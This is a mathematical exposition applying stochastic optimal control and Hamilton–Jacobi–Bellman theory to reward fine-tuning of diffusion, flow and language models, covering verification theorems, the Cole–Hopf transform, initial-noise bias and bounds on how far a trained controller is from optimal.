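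Uniqueness is harder to prove when the state and the cost depend on each other. For the general case of such systems, Hu, Ji and Xue (2019), in *The existence and uniqueness of viscosity solution*, prove only that the value function is the smallest viscosity solution within a class of Lipschitz functions. In fine-tuning, the cost does not affect the state.

### Reading off a control

The classical formula for the control uses the slope of V, so knowing V exactly is not enough at points where V has no slope. In the example, û is the sign of ∂ₓV. PyTorch returns 0 for the derivative of |x| at 0, so a controller that applies automatic differentiation to the exact V never leaves x = 0 and earns 0, while the optimum is 1.

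A flow model starts from Gaussian noise, which has probability zero of landing exactly on a corner of a Lipschitz V. But the control still jumps across the corner, so two almost identical noise vectors on either side should go to quite different outputs. A network that computes a continuous function can only approximate this jump.

Zhou and collaborators published a verification theorem for viscosity solutions in 1997, and a corrected proof appeared in 2005. *Quantum Feedback Control* (2008) explains how to apply the theorem to problems in physics. Gozzi and Russo state a version for minimisation. With the signs reversed for maximisation, it starts with a continuous viscosity solution w and a candidate control with its path. At almost every time, one must supply numbers p, q and Q that are the time derivative, slope and second derivative of a smooth function touching w from below at the current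 state, considering only present and later times. If these numbers satisfy the HJB equation and the candidate's push attains the maximum in it, the control is optimal from the path's starting point.

In the example, u = 1 moves the point off the corner immediately. From then on p = −1 and q = 1, so p + qu = 0 and u = 1 is optimal from 0. By symmetry, u = −1 is also optimal. Under u = 0 the point stays on the corner, where every function touching V from below has p ≤ −1. Then p + qu = p, which cannot be 0, so the theorem does not certify this control.

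*A Verification Theorem for an Optimal Control Problem* (2026), which concerns controlled fluid flow, emphasises that the viscosity approach makes only mild assumptions about V. The difficulty lies instead in finding p, q and Q along the path. In *Verification theorem and construction of ε-optimal controls* (2007), Fabbri, Gozzi and Święch concede that their version of the condition may hold in practice only if the function is "nice". They also construct controls that come within any chosen ε of the optimum, which is a more realistic aim for a neural network than exact optimality.

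Zhang requires the solution to be semiconcave. For maximisation, the equivalent condition is that V becomes convex after adding a large enough multiple of |x|². This condition allows a corner like the one in |x| but rules out the ridge of the tent.

### What noise restores

When noise acts in every direction, the sampler spends no time in any set of zero volume. An equation that holds almost everywhere in space therefore holds at almost every moment along every path, so the ridge counterexample no longer applies.

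De Feo uses this fact for problems in which the drift and the running cost may jump. The test functions must have second derivatives whose p-th power is integrable, but these derivatives need not be continuous. If p is at least the dimension, the resulting solution has second derivatives almost everywhere and satisfies the HJB equation there. De Feo then obtains a verification theorem and, for bounded drift and noise, an optimal feedback control. This generality would matter for a network that routes each input to one of several sub-networks, because its drift jumps where the routing changes. It is unnecessary for an ordinary network, whose drift is continuous. De Feo proves the theorems for an infinite horizon with discounting, but points to later work on finite horizons with additive noise, which is closer to fine-tuning.

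Noise makes V smooth, but weak noise leaves it nearly cornered. Take b = 0, T = 1 and α = σ², so that moving the point costs the same at every noise level. Let the reward be r(x) = σ² log(2 cosh(x/σ²)), a rounded version of |x|. Then

V(t, x) = σ² log(2 cosh(x/σ²)) + (1 − t)/2.

V has time derivative −½, slope tanh(x/σ²), and second derivative (1 − tanh²(x/σ²))/σ². The left side of the HJB equation is therefore −½ + ½(1 − tanh²) + ½tanh² = 0. The classical theorem applies, and the unique optimal change to the drift is σû = tanh(x/σ²). At σ = 0.1, this rises from −0.76 to 0.76 between x = −0.01 and x = 0.01, so a network would have to fit an almost vertical step. As σ goes to zero, V converges to |x| + (1 − t)/2, which again has a corner at x = 0.

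Noise also cannot smooth V at the final time T. If a detector gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, V is smooth before T but does not meet the classical theorem's requirement of continuity up to T.

### Flow models without noise

A deterministic sampler turns the HJB equation into a first-order one. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* poses the problem by adding the control directly to the drift, dX = (b + u)dt, with a penalty f(|u|) on its size. In terms of reward, the aim is to maximise r(X_T) − ∫f(|u|)dt, and the equation is

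∂ₜV + b·∇V + max over u of { u·∇V − f(|u|) } = 0.

Where V is differentiable, the best push points along ∇V and has size (f′)⁻¹(|∇V|). For f(s) = s²/2, the push is ∇V. For f(s) = s⁴/4, its size is the cube root of |∇V|, so an eightfold increase in |∇V| only doubles the push.

The algorithm trains u without solving this equation. It runs the current model forward, computes ∇r at the output, and carries this vector backwards along the path as the adjoint p of the maximum principle (here without noise). It then trains u to match the push that the formula above gives with p in place of ∇V.

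According to the paper's main theorem, an optimal control of this form exists whenever f is continuously differentiable, strictly convex and increasing. The proof uses the maximum principle, which does not show that an optimal control exists, and the theorem is too broad as stated. For example, the penalty f(s) = √(1 + s²) − 1 meets its conditions. But with b = 0, T = 1 and r(x) = 2x, applying a constant control c from 0 gives an objective value of 2c − √(1 + c²) + 1, which has no upper limit, so no optimal control exists. The polynomial penalties in the experiments avoid this problem if the reward has bounded slope.

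A more practical difficulty is that poor controls can also match their targets, as u = 0 did in the earlier example with the two-peaked reward −(x² − 1)². There p is constant along each path, so for f(s) = s²/2 a constant push from x₀ to an endpoint y matches its target exactly when y − x₀ = r′(y), or 4y³ − 3y = x₀. For every x₀ between −1 and 1, this has three solutions. From x₀ = 0.2:

| Endpoint y | Reward minus penalty |
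|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.28 |
| −0.83 | −0.63 |
| −0.07 | −1.03 |

Doing nothing gives −0.92, so one of the three is worse than the base model. A single feedback rule can have zero loss on all its paths and still be wrong for many of them. One such rule sends every start above −1 towards the right-hand peak, although the left-hand peak is better for starts between −1 and 0, which make up 34% of standard Gaussian noise. Training from u = 0 would probably avoid this mistake, because the initial targets point to the nearer peak, but we could not confirm that from the loss value alone. Domingo-Enrich and Han's result on critical points of the loss does not apply here, because it is for samplers with noise.

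We can therefore conclude only that a control with zero loss satisfies a necessary condition for optimality along its paths. According to the paper, exact sampling from the usual reward-weighted target also requires a noisy sampler with a memoryless schedule.

Some of the paper's runs also seem to have stopped well short of the optimum. On FLUX.2-Klein, a text-to-image model with 4 billion parameters, training through all 20 sampling steps raised the average human-preference score from 0.290 to 0.382. Training through only the last step raised it to 0.413 and took 32 seconds per update instead of 345. A 20-step control could match the one-step control by staying at zero until the last step, so its best objective value must be at least as high. The published scores leave out the penalty, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but incomplete optimisation is a likely explanation. The paper describes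 the long backward calculation as prone to accumulating errors.

Policy iteration approximates V itself. It alternates between computing the value of the current control and using the slope of that value to choose the next control. Each new control depends on a derivative, so without noise the functions can lose smoothness from round to round until the next step is no longer well defined. Tang, Tran and Zhang (2023), in *Policy iteration for the deterministic control problems*, fix this by adding artificial viscosity proportional to the grid spacing h. The limit of the iteration is then within order √h of V. However, their bound on the squared error after n rounds contains the factor 2⁻ⁿ exp(C exp(CT)/h) for some constant C, so the number of rounds needed to make the bound small grows at least in proportion to 1/h. *Policy Iteration for Stationary Discounted Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman Equations*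 (2026) extends the approach to discounted problems without a final time. Both methods need a grid, so neither is feasible for images.

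## The fine-tuning problem and its exact solution

The HJB equation for fine-tuning is easier to solve than most. When the sampler has noise, a change of variable makes the equation linear. Its solution is then an average over runs of the base model, so no grid is needed.

### A change of variable

Write h = exp(V/α), so that V = α log h. The derivatives of V become

∂ₜV = α ∂ₜh/h, ∇V = α ∇h/h, ΔV = α Δh/h − α|∇h|²/h².

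Put these into the HJB equation. The last part of ΔV contributes −(ασ²/2)|∇h|²/h², and the quadratic term (σ²/2α)|∇V|² contributes the same amount with a plus sign. The two cancel, and what remains is

∂ₜh + b·∇h + (σ²/2)Δh = 0, with h(T, x) = exp(r(x)/α).

This substitution is the Cole–Hopf transform. By Itô's formula, the linear equation means that h(t, X_t) has no average drift along a run of the base model, so its value now equals its average value at time T. Hence

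V(t, x) = α log E_base[ exp(r(X_T)/α) | X_t = x ],

u*(t, x) = σ∇V/α = σ∇log h.

If σ is a matrix, its transpose σᵀ multiplies the gradient. *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control* (Tang, 2024) derives the same formulas but adds the control to the drift as u instead of σu, so the optimal control has a second factor of σ.

One can estimate V at a half-finished output by running the base model from there many times, averaging exp(r/α), taking the logarithm and multiplying by α. The result is never below the average reward of those runs. It approaches that average as α grows, and the highest reward the base model can reach as α shrinks to zero. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe fine-tuning methods with no KL term as the limit where α shrinks to zero.

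The estimate is unreliable when α is small. Suppose a detector gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the base model passes with probability p from the current state. Then V = α log(1 + (e^{1/α} − 1)p). For p = 0.01 and α = 0.1, V is 0.54. But a hundred runs of the base model contain no pass 37% of the time, and the estimate is then 0.

Tang suggests an approximation that is easier to compute. It swaps the logarithm and the average, which replaces V with the base model's expected reward, though Tang acknowledges that its accuracy is unclear in general. In the Brownian example with linear reward ax, the swap changes V only by a²(1 − t)/2. This amount does not depend on x, so the control is still exact, but it would not be for a curved reward.

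The cancellation requires a quadratic penalty and a control that enters through the same σ as the noise. *Generalized Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control and FBSDEs* (Wang and Wang, 2026) allows other running costs. Its HJB equation is in general fully nonlinear, and it describes V through a coupled pair of stochastic equations, one running forward in time and one backward.

### The optimal path distribution

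There is a second route to the same answer that never differentiates V. Fix a starting point x₀. Give each path of the base model the weight exp(r(X_T)/α), divide by the average weight h(0, x₀), and write P* for the resulting distribution over paths. For any control u of finite energy, the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(P^u ‖ P*) = KL(P^u ‖ P^base) − E[r(X_T)]/α + log h(0, x₀).

Multiplying by α and rearranging,

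J(0, x₀; u) = V(0, x₀) − α KL(P^u ‖ P*).

A divergence is never negative, so no control does better than V, and a control attains V exactly when its paths have distribution P*. By Girsanov's theorem, the divergence equals ½E∫|u − u*|² dt, so this is the identity from the verification proof in another form. The argument also covers pass/fail rewards, which the classical theorem excludes because of their jump at time T. Mirafzali and Marinescu note that Boué and Dupuis proved the optimal-value formula for every bounded measurable function of the Brownian path.

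The weight depends on a path only through its endpoint. So among paths that end at a given output, P* and the base model have the same distribution, and the outputs follow

p*(x) = p_base(x) exp(r(x)/α) / Z, with Z = h(0, x₀).

This is the tilted distribution, which also maximises E[r] − α KL(outputs ‖ base outputs) over all output distributions, as Tang recalls. So from a fixed start, penalising paths and penalising outputs lead to the same optimal outputs, even though a wasteful control, such as the delayed push in the Brownian example, has a larger path penalty than its outputs require.

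In the detector example, tilting raises a 1% pass rate to 2.7% at α = 1, to 60% at α = 0.2 and to 99.6% at α = 0.1. The passing images keep their relative frequencies from the base model because they all have the same reward. With no penalty, every distribution over passing images is equally good, so the objective does not discourage the uniform pale backgrounds that Zhang and Liu found in their unpenalised model.

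If the reward has a known maximum r_max, an engineer can sample the tilted distribution p* exactly, without any control, by drawing outputs from the base model and keeping each one with probability exp((r − r_max)/α). This takes an average of exp(r_max/α)/Z draws per kept output, or about 100 for the detector at α = 0.1. Tang points out that for an unbounded reward the corresponding method needs infinitely many draws on average. Rejection sampling is too slow for a product, but an engineer could use it on a few prompts to get reference samples from the exact optimum.

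### Rewards that grow too fast

The formula for V gives a finite number only if E_base[exp(r(X_T)/α)] is finite. This expectation is always finite when the reward is bounded, and it is finite for an unbounded reward if the base model produces high-reward outputs rarely enough.

In the Brownian example, still with α = 1, take the reward r(x) = cx²/2 with c > 0. From state x at time t, the base output is Gaussian with mean x and variance 1 − t. Its density falls off as exp(−y²/(2(1 − t))), while the weight grows as exp(cy²/2), so the average is finite only if c(1 − t) < 1. In that case

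V(t, x) = cx² / (2(1 − c(1 − t))) − ½ log(1 − c(1 − t)).

At time 0 the condition is c < 1, and when it holds, the tilted output follows N(0, 1/(1 − c)). For c = 0.5 the variance is 2 and the optimal control is u* = x/(1 + t). For c = 0.99 the variance is 100. For c = 2, which gives the reward x² used earlier, V is infinite for all t ≤ 0.5.

The constant pushes tried earlier make the objective as large as one likes, so the infinity is not an artefact of the transform. Training would increase the objective indefinitely, and a better optimiser would only do so faster. A larger penalty helps, because for general α the condition at time 0 is c < α, meaning the penalty weight must exceed the curvature of the reward.

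In the same example with c = 0.5, swapping the logarithm and the average gives the control x/2 instead of the correct x/(1 + t). The output variance is then 1.72 instead of 2.

Real reward models are usually less prone to this problem. The output of a network built only from linear layers and ReLU units grows at most linearly in its input, so V is finite for every α if the base outputs have Gaussian tails.

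### A loop with finitely many steps

Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024), in *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, study the finite loop that a computer runs, for the sampler known as DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model). At step k the base model draws the next point from a Gaussian with mean μ_k(x) and variance s_k² in each coordinate. The control shifts the mean by δ, at a price of β_k|δ|²/(2s_k²), where β_k is a penalty weight that may differ from step to step. The value function satisfies the Bellman equation

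V_k(x) = max over δ of { E[ V_{k+1}(μ_k(x) + δ + s_k ε) ] − β_k|δ|²/(2s_k²) }.

They assume that the reward is known and that both the reward and the pretrained score are Lipschitz with Lipschitz gradients. (The score is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. The network approximates it, and μ_k depends on it.) They do not assume that the reward is concave.

The proof works backwards from the last step. Let L_{k+1} be a Lipschitz constant for the gradient of V_{k+1}. As δ varies, the first term in the braces curves upwards by at most L_{k+1}, and the penalty curves downwards by β_k/s_k². The theorem requires

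1 − s_k² L_{k+1}/β_k ≥ λ_k for some λ_k between 0 and 1,

which amounts to a lower bound on β_k. The penalty then wins, the expression in braces is strongly concave, and there is exactly one best shift:

δ* = (s_k²/β_k) E[ ∇V_{k+1}(μ_k(x) + δ* + s_k ε) ].

The shift appears on both sides, unlike in the explicit continuous-time formula. Han and colleagues use this equation to show that the optimal control is Lipschitz in x and differentiable with a Lipschitz gradient. They then show that V_k has the properties assumed of V_{k+1}, so the induction continues. They conclude that a unique optimal control exists and that V is the only continuously differentiable solution of the Bellman equation. They also use these bounds to prove that a form of policy iteration converges.

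The regularity matters because a neural network has trouble representing a control that jumps. But the lower bound on the weights can be restrictive. The guaranteed constant L_k grows at every backward step by a factor of at least 1/(a_kλ_k), where a_k < 1 is the DDPM schedule's scaling factor. Growth of 10% per step over 50 steps multiplies the constant by 117. To satisfy the bound at the early steps, a developer might have to choose weights so large that fine-tuning hardly changes those steps.

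The loop needs some lower bound on the weight to have a unique optimum. For example, there can be two optima when the loop has a single step with s = 1 and μ = 0, and the reward is bounded with equal narrow peaks at −3 and 3. If the weight is small, shifting left and shifting right are equally good, and both are better than not shifting. In continuous time the noise makes the optimum unique, because the control can be delayed until it is clear which way the process is drifting.

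For the same reason, the best loop with finitely many steps does not reach the tilted distribution exactly, since the control can shift the mean of each Gaussian step but not change its shape. For the reward x²/4, we can solve the Bellman equation by hand and compute the gap, although the theorem excludes this reward because it is not Lipschitz. The tilted distribution then has variance 2. With one step from the origin, the best control is zero and the output variance is 1. With ten equal steps the variance is 1.86, and it approaches 2 as the number of steps grows.

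### The initial-noise bias

So far every run has started from the same point x₀. A real generator starts from random noise, and fine-tuning leaves the distribution of that noise alone. Each starting point has its own normalising constant, h(0, x₀) = exp(V(0, x₀)/α), so the optimal joint distribution of start and output is

p*(x₀, x_T) = p_base(x₀, x_T) exp( (r(x_T) − V(0, x₀))/α ).

The outputs of this distribution need not follow the tilted distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this discrepancy the initial value function bias. The control can favour good outputs among runs from the same starting point, but can't make promising starting points more common. Rejection sampling avoids this bias because it discards unpromising starting points along with their outputs.

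In the extreme case of a noiseless sampler, each starting point leads to exactly one output, so V(0, x₀) = r(x_T), the exponent is zero, and the optimal generator is the base model regardless of the reward. The flow-model method of the previous section avoids this only by adding the control directly to the drift and dropping the KL penalty.

Intermediate cases are easy to calculate in one dimension. Let X_0 follow N(0, ρ) and let the base model be dX = √(1 − ρ) dB on [0, 1], so its output follows N(0, 1) for every ρ between 0 and 1. Here ρ is the share of the output's variance that comes from the starting noise. With r(x) = ax and α = 1, the tilted distribution is N(a, 1). The optimal control is the constant a√(1 − ρ), and it produces N(a(1 − ρ), 1). If half the variance comes from the starting noise, fine-tuning achieves half the intended shift.

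The verification theorem correctly certifies that control as optimal for J. To prove that the outputs follow the tilted distribution, one therefore has to know not only that the control is optimal but also how the output depends on the starting noise.

*Are we really tilting?* (2026) calculates the bias for Gaussian targets with the noise schedules that developers use. The fine-tuned mean moves too little, and the covariance is too large. No schedule removes the bias as long as the output depends on the starting point.

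### Memoryless noise

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the bias by choosing σ(t) so that the base model's output is independent of its starting noise x₀. They call such a sampler memoryless. Because x₀ then gives no information about the reward, V(0, x₀) is the same for every x₀, and the fine-tuned model's outputs follow the tilted distribution. Mirafzali and Marinescu add that this choice removes the bias for every reward only if the starting noise and the output are independent.

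Many flow models learn to follow the straight path (1 − t)·noise + t·data for t from 0 to 1. For these, the schedule that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues recommend is

σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t.

The noise is infinite at the start, which erases the influence of X_0, and it falls to zero as the output forms. The continuous-time limit of DDPM already has the corresponding schedule. Flow models and the DDIM sampler (denoising diffusion implicit models) usually run without noise (σ = 0), so a developer has to add it for fine-tuning.

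Other schedules are also memoryless. The paper's necessary and sufficient condition reduces, after some algebra, to ∫₀ᵗ σ² ds being infinite for every t > 0, so a fixed fraction of the recommended variance also satisfies it. *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025) multiplies the variance by 1 − κ, for some κ between 0 and 1, to reduce the noise left in the final samples.

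Theorem 1 of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues shows that, within their family of samplers, fine-tuning must use the full schedule above if the model is to sample the tilted distribution under every noise schedule a developer might deploy it with, including no noise.

This schedule works because it makes the base sampler the exact time reversal of a process that gradually adds independent Gaussian noise to data. Let p_t be the base model's density at time t. If the same process adds noise to tilted data instead, the density at time t is p_t(x)h(t, x)/Z, and its score is ∇log p_t + ∇log h. The optimal control adds the second term, ∇log h, to the base model's score. The fine-tuned network is therefore the one that perfect pretraining on tilted data would have produced, and the usual correction to the drift lets it run at any noise level. A scaled-down memoryless schedule gives tilted outputs if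 the deployed sampler keeps that schedule, but the theorem does not guarantee them if the noise is turned off after fine-tuning.

The memoryless schedule cannot be run exactly on a computer because σ is infinite at t = 0. *Are we really tilting?* reports that the schedule is numerically unstable near that point and that practitioners use alternatives that are not memoryless, which brings the bias back. In one comparison by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, fine-tuning with σ = 1 throughout produced more varied images than the memoryless schedule but scored lower on reward and the other quality measures.

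Step size causes another difficulty. In theory the base model has the same output distribution with and without noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues measured its average ImageReward, a learned human-preference score, for different numbers of sampling steps:

| Steps | Memoryless noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.28 | −1.39 |
| 20 | −2.28 | −1.02 |
| 40 | −1.38 | −0.92 |
| 100 | −0.88 | −0.88 |

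The noisy and noiseless samplers agree at 100 steps, but the fine-tuning runs used 40, where the noisy base model was clearly worse. The KL penalty in training therefore measured distance from a worse generator than the one users would otherwise have had.

### Changing the starting noise

The alternative is to let fine-tuning change the distribution of X_0 as well. Mirafzali and Marinescu credit this approach to Uehara and colleagues, and Tang gives it a rigorous treatment. The penalty now includes α times the divergence between the new starting distribution ν and the old one, p_noise. The problem splits in two: first find the optimal control and V as before, then choose ν to maximise the average of V(0, X_0) minus the new penalty. The best choice is itself a tilt,

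ν*(x₀) ∝ p_noise(x₀) exp(V(0, x₀)/α).

This factor cancels the unwanted −V(0, x₀) in the exponent, so the outputs follow the tilted distribution without any special noise schedule. In the one-dimensional example, the starting distribution moves from N(0, ρ) to N(aρ, ρ), and the control adds the remaining a(1 − ρ) for a total shift of a. As the sampler's own noise goes to zero, the change in the starting distribution produces the entire shift.

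Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that this only moves the difficulty, since sampling ν* requires an additional generative model. The objection is fair, because ν* is a distribution over a space of the same dimension as the output. Tang proposes to sample ν* by solving a second control problem with V(0, ·) as the reward. That problem has its own initial-noise bias unless its process starts from a single point or is memoryless.

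Newer methods nevertheless adjust the starting noise because doing so is convenient. *Variational Flow Maps* (2026) trains a network that maps each prompt or measurement to a promising region of the noise, along with a one-step generator that turns noise into an output. Its fine-tuning takes less than half a pass through the training data. The target is again the tilted distribution, but how closely the pair matches it depends on how well both networks fit.

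### How good the base model has to be

Only some of these conclusions assume that the base model is perfectly trained. The Cole–Hopf formula holds for whatever drift b the network computes, provided the equation for X has a well-behaved solution. From a fixed start, the optimal outputs are then a tilt of that sampler's output distribution, even if the base model is poorly trained.

Memorylessness and the freedom to change σ after training both depend on an exact relation between the network's velocity and the score of the noisy data. If the network has errors, samplers with different σ produce different distributions even with infinitely small steps, so "the base model's distribution" is ambiguous unless one specifies the sampler.

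Tang quotes a bound on the size of these errors. Suppose that σ is bounded away from zero and that the network's score has a root-mean-square error of at most ε at every time. Then the probability of any event under the base model differs from its probability under the data by at most ε√T/2, plus a term for starting from pure noise. The memoryless schedule violates the first condition because its noise vanishes at t = 1. Nobody can measure ε directly, because the true score of the image distribution is unknown.

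Tilting can also magnify the base model's mistakes. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, tilting multiplies the odds of any event by at most exp(R/α), and the increase can reach this bound. Suppose the base model produces a defect in 0.1% of images, and the reward is 1 higher for those images than for all others. At α = 0.2, the exact optimum produces the defect in 13% of images.

*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) offers a partial, reward-free remedy for flow models. A flow that adds no noise during sampling is reversible, and its starting noise completely determines its output, so changing the distribution of starting noise can compensate for errors in the network. This brings the base distribution closer to the data before tilting.

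### Language models

Language models have an exact solution of the same kind, and it needs no differential equation. The state s is the prompt followed by the tokens written so far, where a token is a word or part of a word. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the next token is a. The objective is the expected reward of the finished text minus α times the KL divergence from the base model's distribution over texts. Writing sa for the state after adding token a, the value function satisfies

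V(s) = α log Σₐ π_base(a | s) exp(V(sa)/α),

with V equal to the reward for a finished text. The optimal policy is

π*(a | s) = π_base(a | s) exp( (V(sa) − V(s))/α ).

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues give the general discrete-time version. It follows from the same identity as before, applied to one token at a time.

A toy language with two-token texts illustrates the recursion. Under the base model, each token is A or B with probability ½. The text AA has reward 1, the other three have reward 0, and α = 1. Working backwards gives V(A) = log(½e + ½) = 0.62 and V(B) = 0, so the value before the first token is log(½·1.86 + ½) = 0.36. The optimal policy starts with A 65% of the time and follows it with another A 73% of the time. It therefore generates AA with probability 0.48, up from 0.25 under the base model. The tilted distribution gives AA exactly the same probability as the optimal policy.

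The factors in π* always telescope in this way. When they are multiplied along a text, the intermediate values cancel and leave the base probability times exp((r − V(prompt))/α). There is no initial-noise bias because every run starts from the same prompt. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues attribute this difference from diffusion models to the absence of an iterative sampling process, but a language model does write its text iteratively. Taking finitely many steps also introduces no error, because the policy can choose any distribution over the next token, whereas the diffusion loop can only shift the mean of a Gaussian.

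Verification is equally simple in principle. If a table of numbers satisfies the recursion at every unfinished text and equals the reward at every finished one, then induction backward from the last token shows that the table is V. The proof requires no smoothness or growth conditions, and V is finite when texts have a maximum length and every reward is finite. In practice, the table is too large to check because its size grows exponentially with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens.

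## Bounding how far a controller is from optimal

A trained network only approximates the optimal control, so the verification theorem does not directly apply to it. However, some terms in the theorem's proof are zero only for the optimal control. For any other control, they add up to the optimality gap, which is the best achievable objective minus the controller's objective. A developer can estimate the controller's objective by simulation, but it is harder to bound the best achievable objective from above without knowing V.

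### What the gap measures

Fix the starting point x₀ and write J(u) for J(0, x₀; u). By the identity from the previous section, the gap is α times the divergence of the controller's paths from the optimal ones:

J(u) = V(0, x₀) − α KL(P^u ‖ P*), with KL(P^u ‖ P*) = ½ E ∫₀ᵀ |u − u*|² dt.

This does not require a bounded reward. *Explicit solution of relative entropy weighted control* (2012) instead assumes that the optimal path distribution has a finite KL divergence from the uncontrolled one.

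In the Brownian example with a = 1, the optimal push is 1 and V(0, 0) = 0.5. A constant push of 0.8 gives J = 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48, so the gap is 0.02. The push is 20% too weak, but the objective is only 4% below the optimum because the gap grows with the square of the error. Chertkov (2026), in *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?*, concludes from the same formula that a small feedback error has no first-order effect on performance.

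The average is over the controller's own paths. Comparing u with u* along base-model or optimal paths would give a different number.

The identity also has a version for single paths. For each run under u, compute the path total

S = r(X_T) − (α/2) ∫₀ᵀ |u|² dt − α ∫₀ᵀ u·dB.

The last integral has mean zero, so S has mean J(u). The last two terms sum to −α log(dP^u/dP^base), where the ratio compares how likely the path is under the two samplers, so S = V(0, x₀) − α log(dP^u/dP*). At the optimum, S equals V(0, x₀) on every path. Nüsken and Richter (2020) prove this zero-variance property in *Solving high-dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs using neural networks* and build a training loss from it. For the push of 0.8, S = 0.48 + 0.2B₁, and half its variance is 0.02, exactly the gap. For other controls close to the optimum, the variance of S divided by 2α approximates the gap. This check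 doesn't require knowing V, but a simulated variance leaves out paths that the controller rarely takes.

### An upper bound from the HJB equation

Let W(t, x) be any smooth function that meets the growth condition of the verification theorem. Its residual is the left side of the HJB equation:

R = ∂ₜW + b·∇W + (σ²/2)ΔW + (σ²/2α)|∇W|².

With û = σ∇W/α, the steps of the verification proof give, for any admissible control u,

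J(u) = W(0, x₀) − E[W(T, X_T) − r(X_T)] + E∫₀ᵀ R dt − (α/2) E∫₀ᵀ |u − û|² dt.

Now suppose that W(T, x) ≥ r(x) for every x, and that R ≤ ε at every time and state. The second and fourth terms are then at most zero, and the third is at most εT. So J(u) ≤ W(0, x₀) + εT for every control, and therefore

V(0, x₀) ≤ W(0, x₀) + εT.

A W with ε = 0 is a supersolution. Chertkov proves the corresponding result for costs, where the inequalities are reversed, and notes that adding ε(T − t) to an imperfect W makes it an exact supersolution. A failed check therefore loosens the bound by εT but does not invalidate it. Similarly, if W(T, ·) falls below r by at most η, adding η to W corrects this.

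The condition on R is one-sided, so a very negative residual makes the bound loose but not wrong. But the condition must hold everywhere, so a small average residual is not enough. It must hold even at states that no simulated run has visited, because a better control might reach them.

In the Brownian example, the function W = x + 0.55(1 − t) equals the reward at t = 1, and its residual is R = −0.55 + 0.5 = −0.05 everywhere. With ε = 0, the theorem gives V(0, 0) ≤ 0.55, and subtracting J = 0.48 certifies a gap of at most 0.07. The true gap is 0.02, and the other 0.05 comes from the residual. Since ε may be negative, setting ε = −0.05 improves the bound to V(0, 0) ≤ 0.5, which is exact.

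In this example, J = 0.48 comes from a formula, but for a real generator J is estimated by simulation and has a statistical error. The reward minus penalty of a single run has standard deviation 1 here, so 10,000 runs give a typical 95% lower confidence limit of 0.464 for J, which raises the certified gap from 0.07 to 0.086. S has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.2, so averaging S instead reduces the certified gap to about 0.073. The final claim rests on both a proof about W and a 95% confidence statement about J.

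When the sampler starts from random noise, one averages W(0, X_0) over that noise. There is also a version for the finite loop that a computer runs, with no derivatives in it. The last function must satisfy W_N ≥ r, and at each earlier step k

W_k(x) ≥ α log E_base[ exp(W_{k+1}(X_{k+1})/α) | X_k = x ].

Then W_0(x₀) is at least J for every control of the loop. A well-trained loop may still fall short of this bound, because a control that only shifts Gaussian means cannot reach the tilted distribution exactly. For the reward x²/4 and a single step from the origin, the bound can't go below 0.35, while the best control of the loop achieves 0.25. The gap of 0.10 could be mistaken for poor training.

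### Finding a bounding function

The simplest supersolution is a constant. If no reward exceeds r_max, then W = r_max has zero residual and lies above r, so V ≤ r_max. This shows, without solving an equation, that a controller with J = 0.95 on a pass/fail detector, where r_max = 1, is within 0.05 of optimal. The constant may well be the only bounding function that anyone can verify exactly for a large image model, but the bound is loose when high rewards are rare. In the earlier detector example, with a base pass rate of 1% and α = 0.1, V is 0.54 and the constant bound is 1.

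The Cole–Hopf transform makes the search for better functions easier. Writing W = α log g turns the supersolution condition into

∂ₜg + b·∇g + (σ²/2)Δg ≤ 0, with g(T, x) ≥ exp(r(x)/α),

which is linear in g. An average of two valid functions is again valid, so finding the smallest g(0, x₀) within a family of polynomials is a convex problem. *Suboptimal Stabilizing Controllers for Linearly Solvable System* (2015) works with polynomials of this kind, and its bound never gets worse as their degree rises. But if a polynomial is within ε of the exact exponentiated value function, the resulting error in the value is at most −λ log(1 − ε/η), where λ plays the role of α and η = exp(−max|V|/λ). For max|V| = 10λ, the bound is useful only if ε is below 0.000045. The dimension is a bigger obstacle, since a polynomial of degree four in 10,000 variables has about 4 × 10¹⁴ coefficients.

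In an electricity grid, random fluctuations enter at every node but control acts only at the generators, so the Cole–Hopf transform does not make the HJB equation linear. Chertkov gets a bounding function by adding fictitious control at the other nodes so that the transformed equation is linear. Extra control can only lower the optimal cost, so the enlarged problem's value is a lower bound on the true one. On a standard 118-node test grid after a severe loss of load, the method certifies that a simple generator controller is within 2.8% of optimal when the noise is the same everywhere. With uneven noise the bound is 39%, and it falls to 1.2% when control at each generator is penalized in proportion to the local noise variance. A large certified gap can therefore result from how the objective penalizes control, as well as from a bad controller.

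Fine-tuning does not need the enlargement because the control already acts wherever the noise does. The construction would express V as an average over base-model runs, and that average would then have to be estimated.

A generator stops at a finite time T, so a uniform bound on the residual is enough. For noiseless systems that run forever, *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) gives an example where a residual below any chosen δ still adds up to infinity along the path. The paper therefore requires the residual to be at most ε times the running cost of the state. The cost of the controller derived from the approximate value function then exceeds the optimum by at most a fraction 2ε/(1 − ε), or 10.5% for ε = 0.05.

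### Estimating V by sampling

Instead of a bounding function, one can use the previous section's estimate of V, the log-average of exp(r/α) over n base-model runs from x₀. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality this estimate is too low on average, and subtracting J from it makes a controller look closer to optimal than it is. Chertkov puts the bias for large samples at about α/(2·ESS) in the notation used here, where ESS is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same precision.

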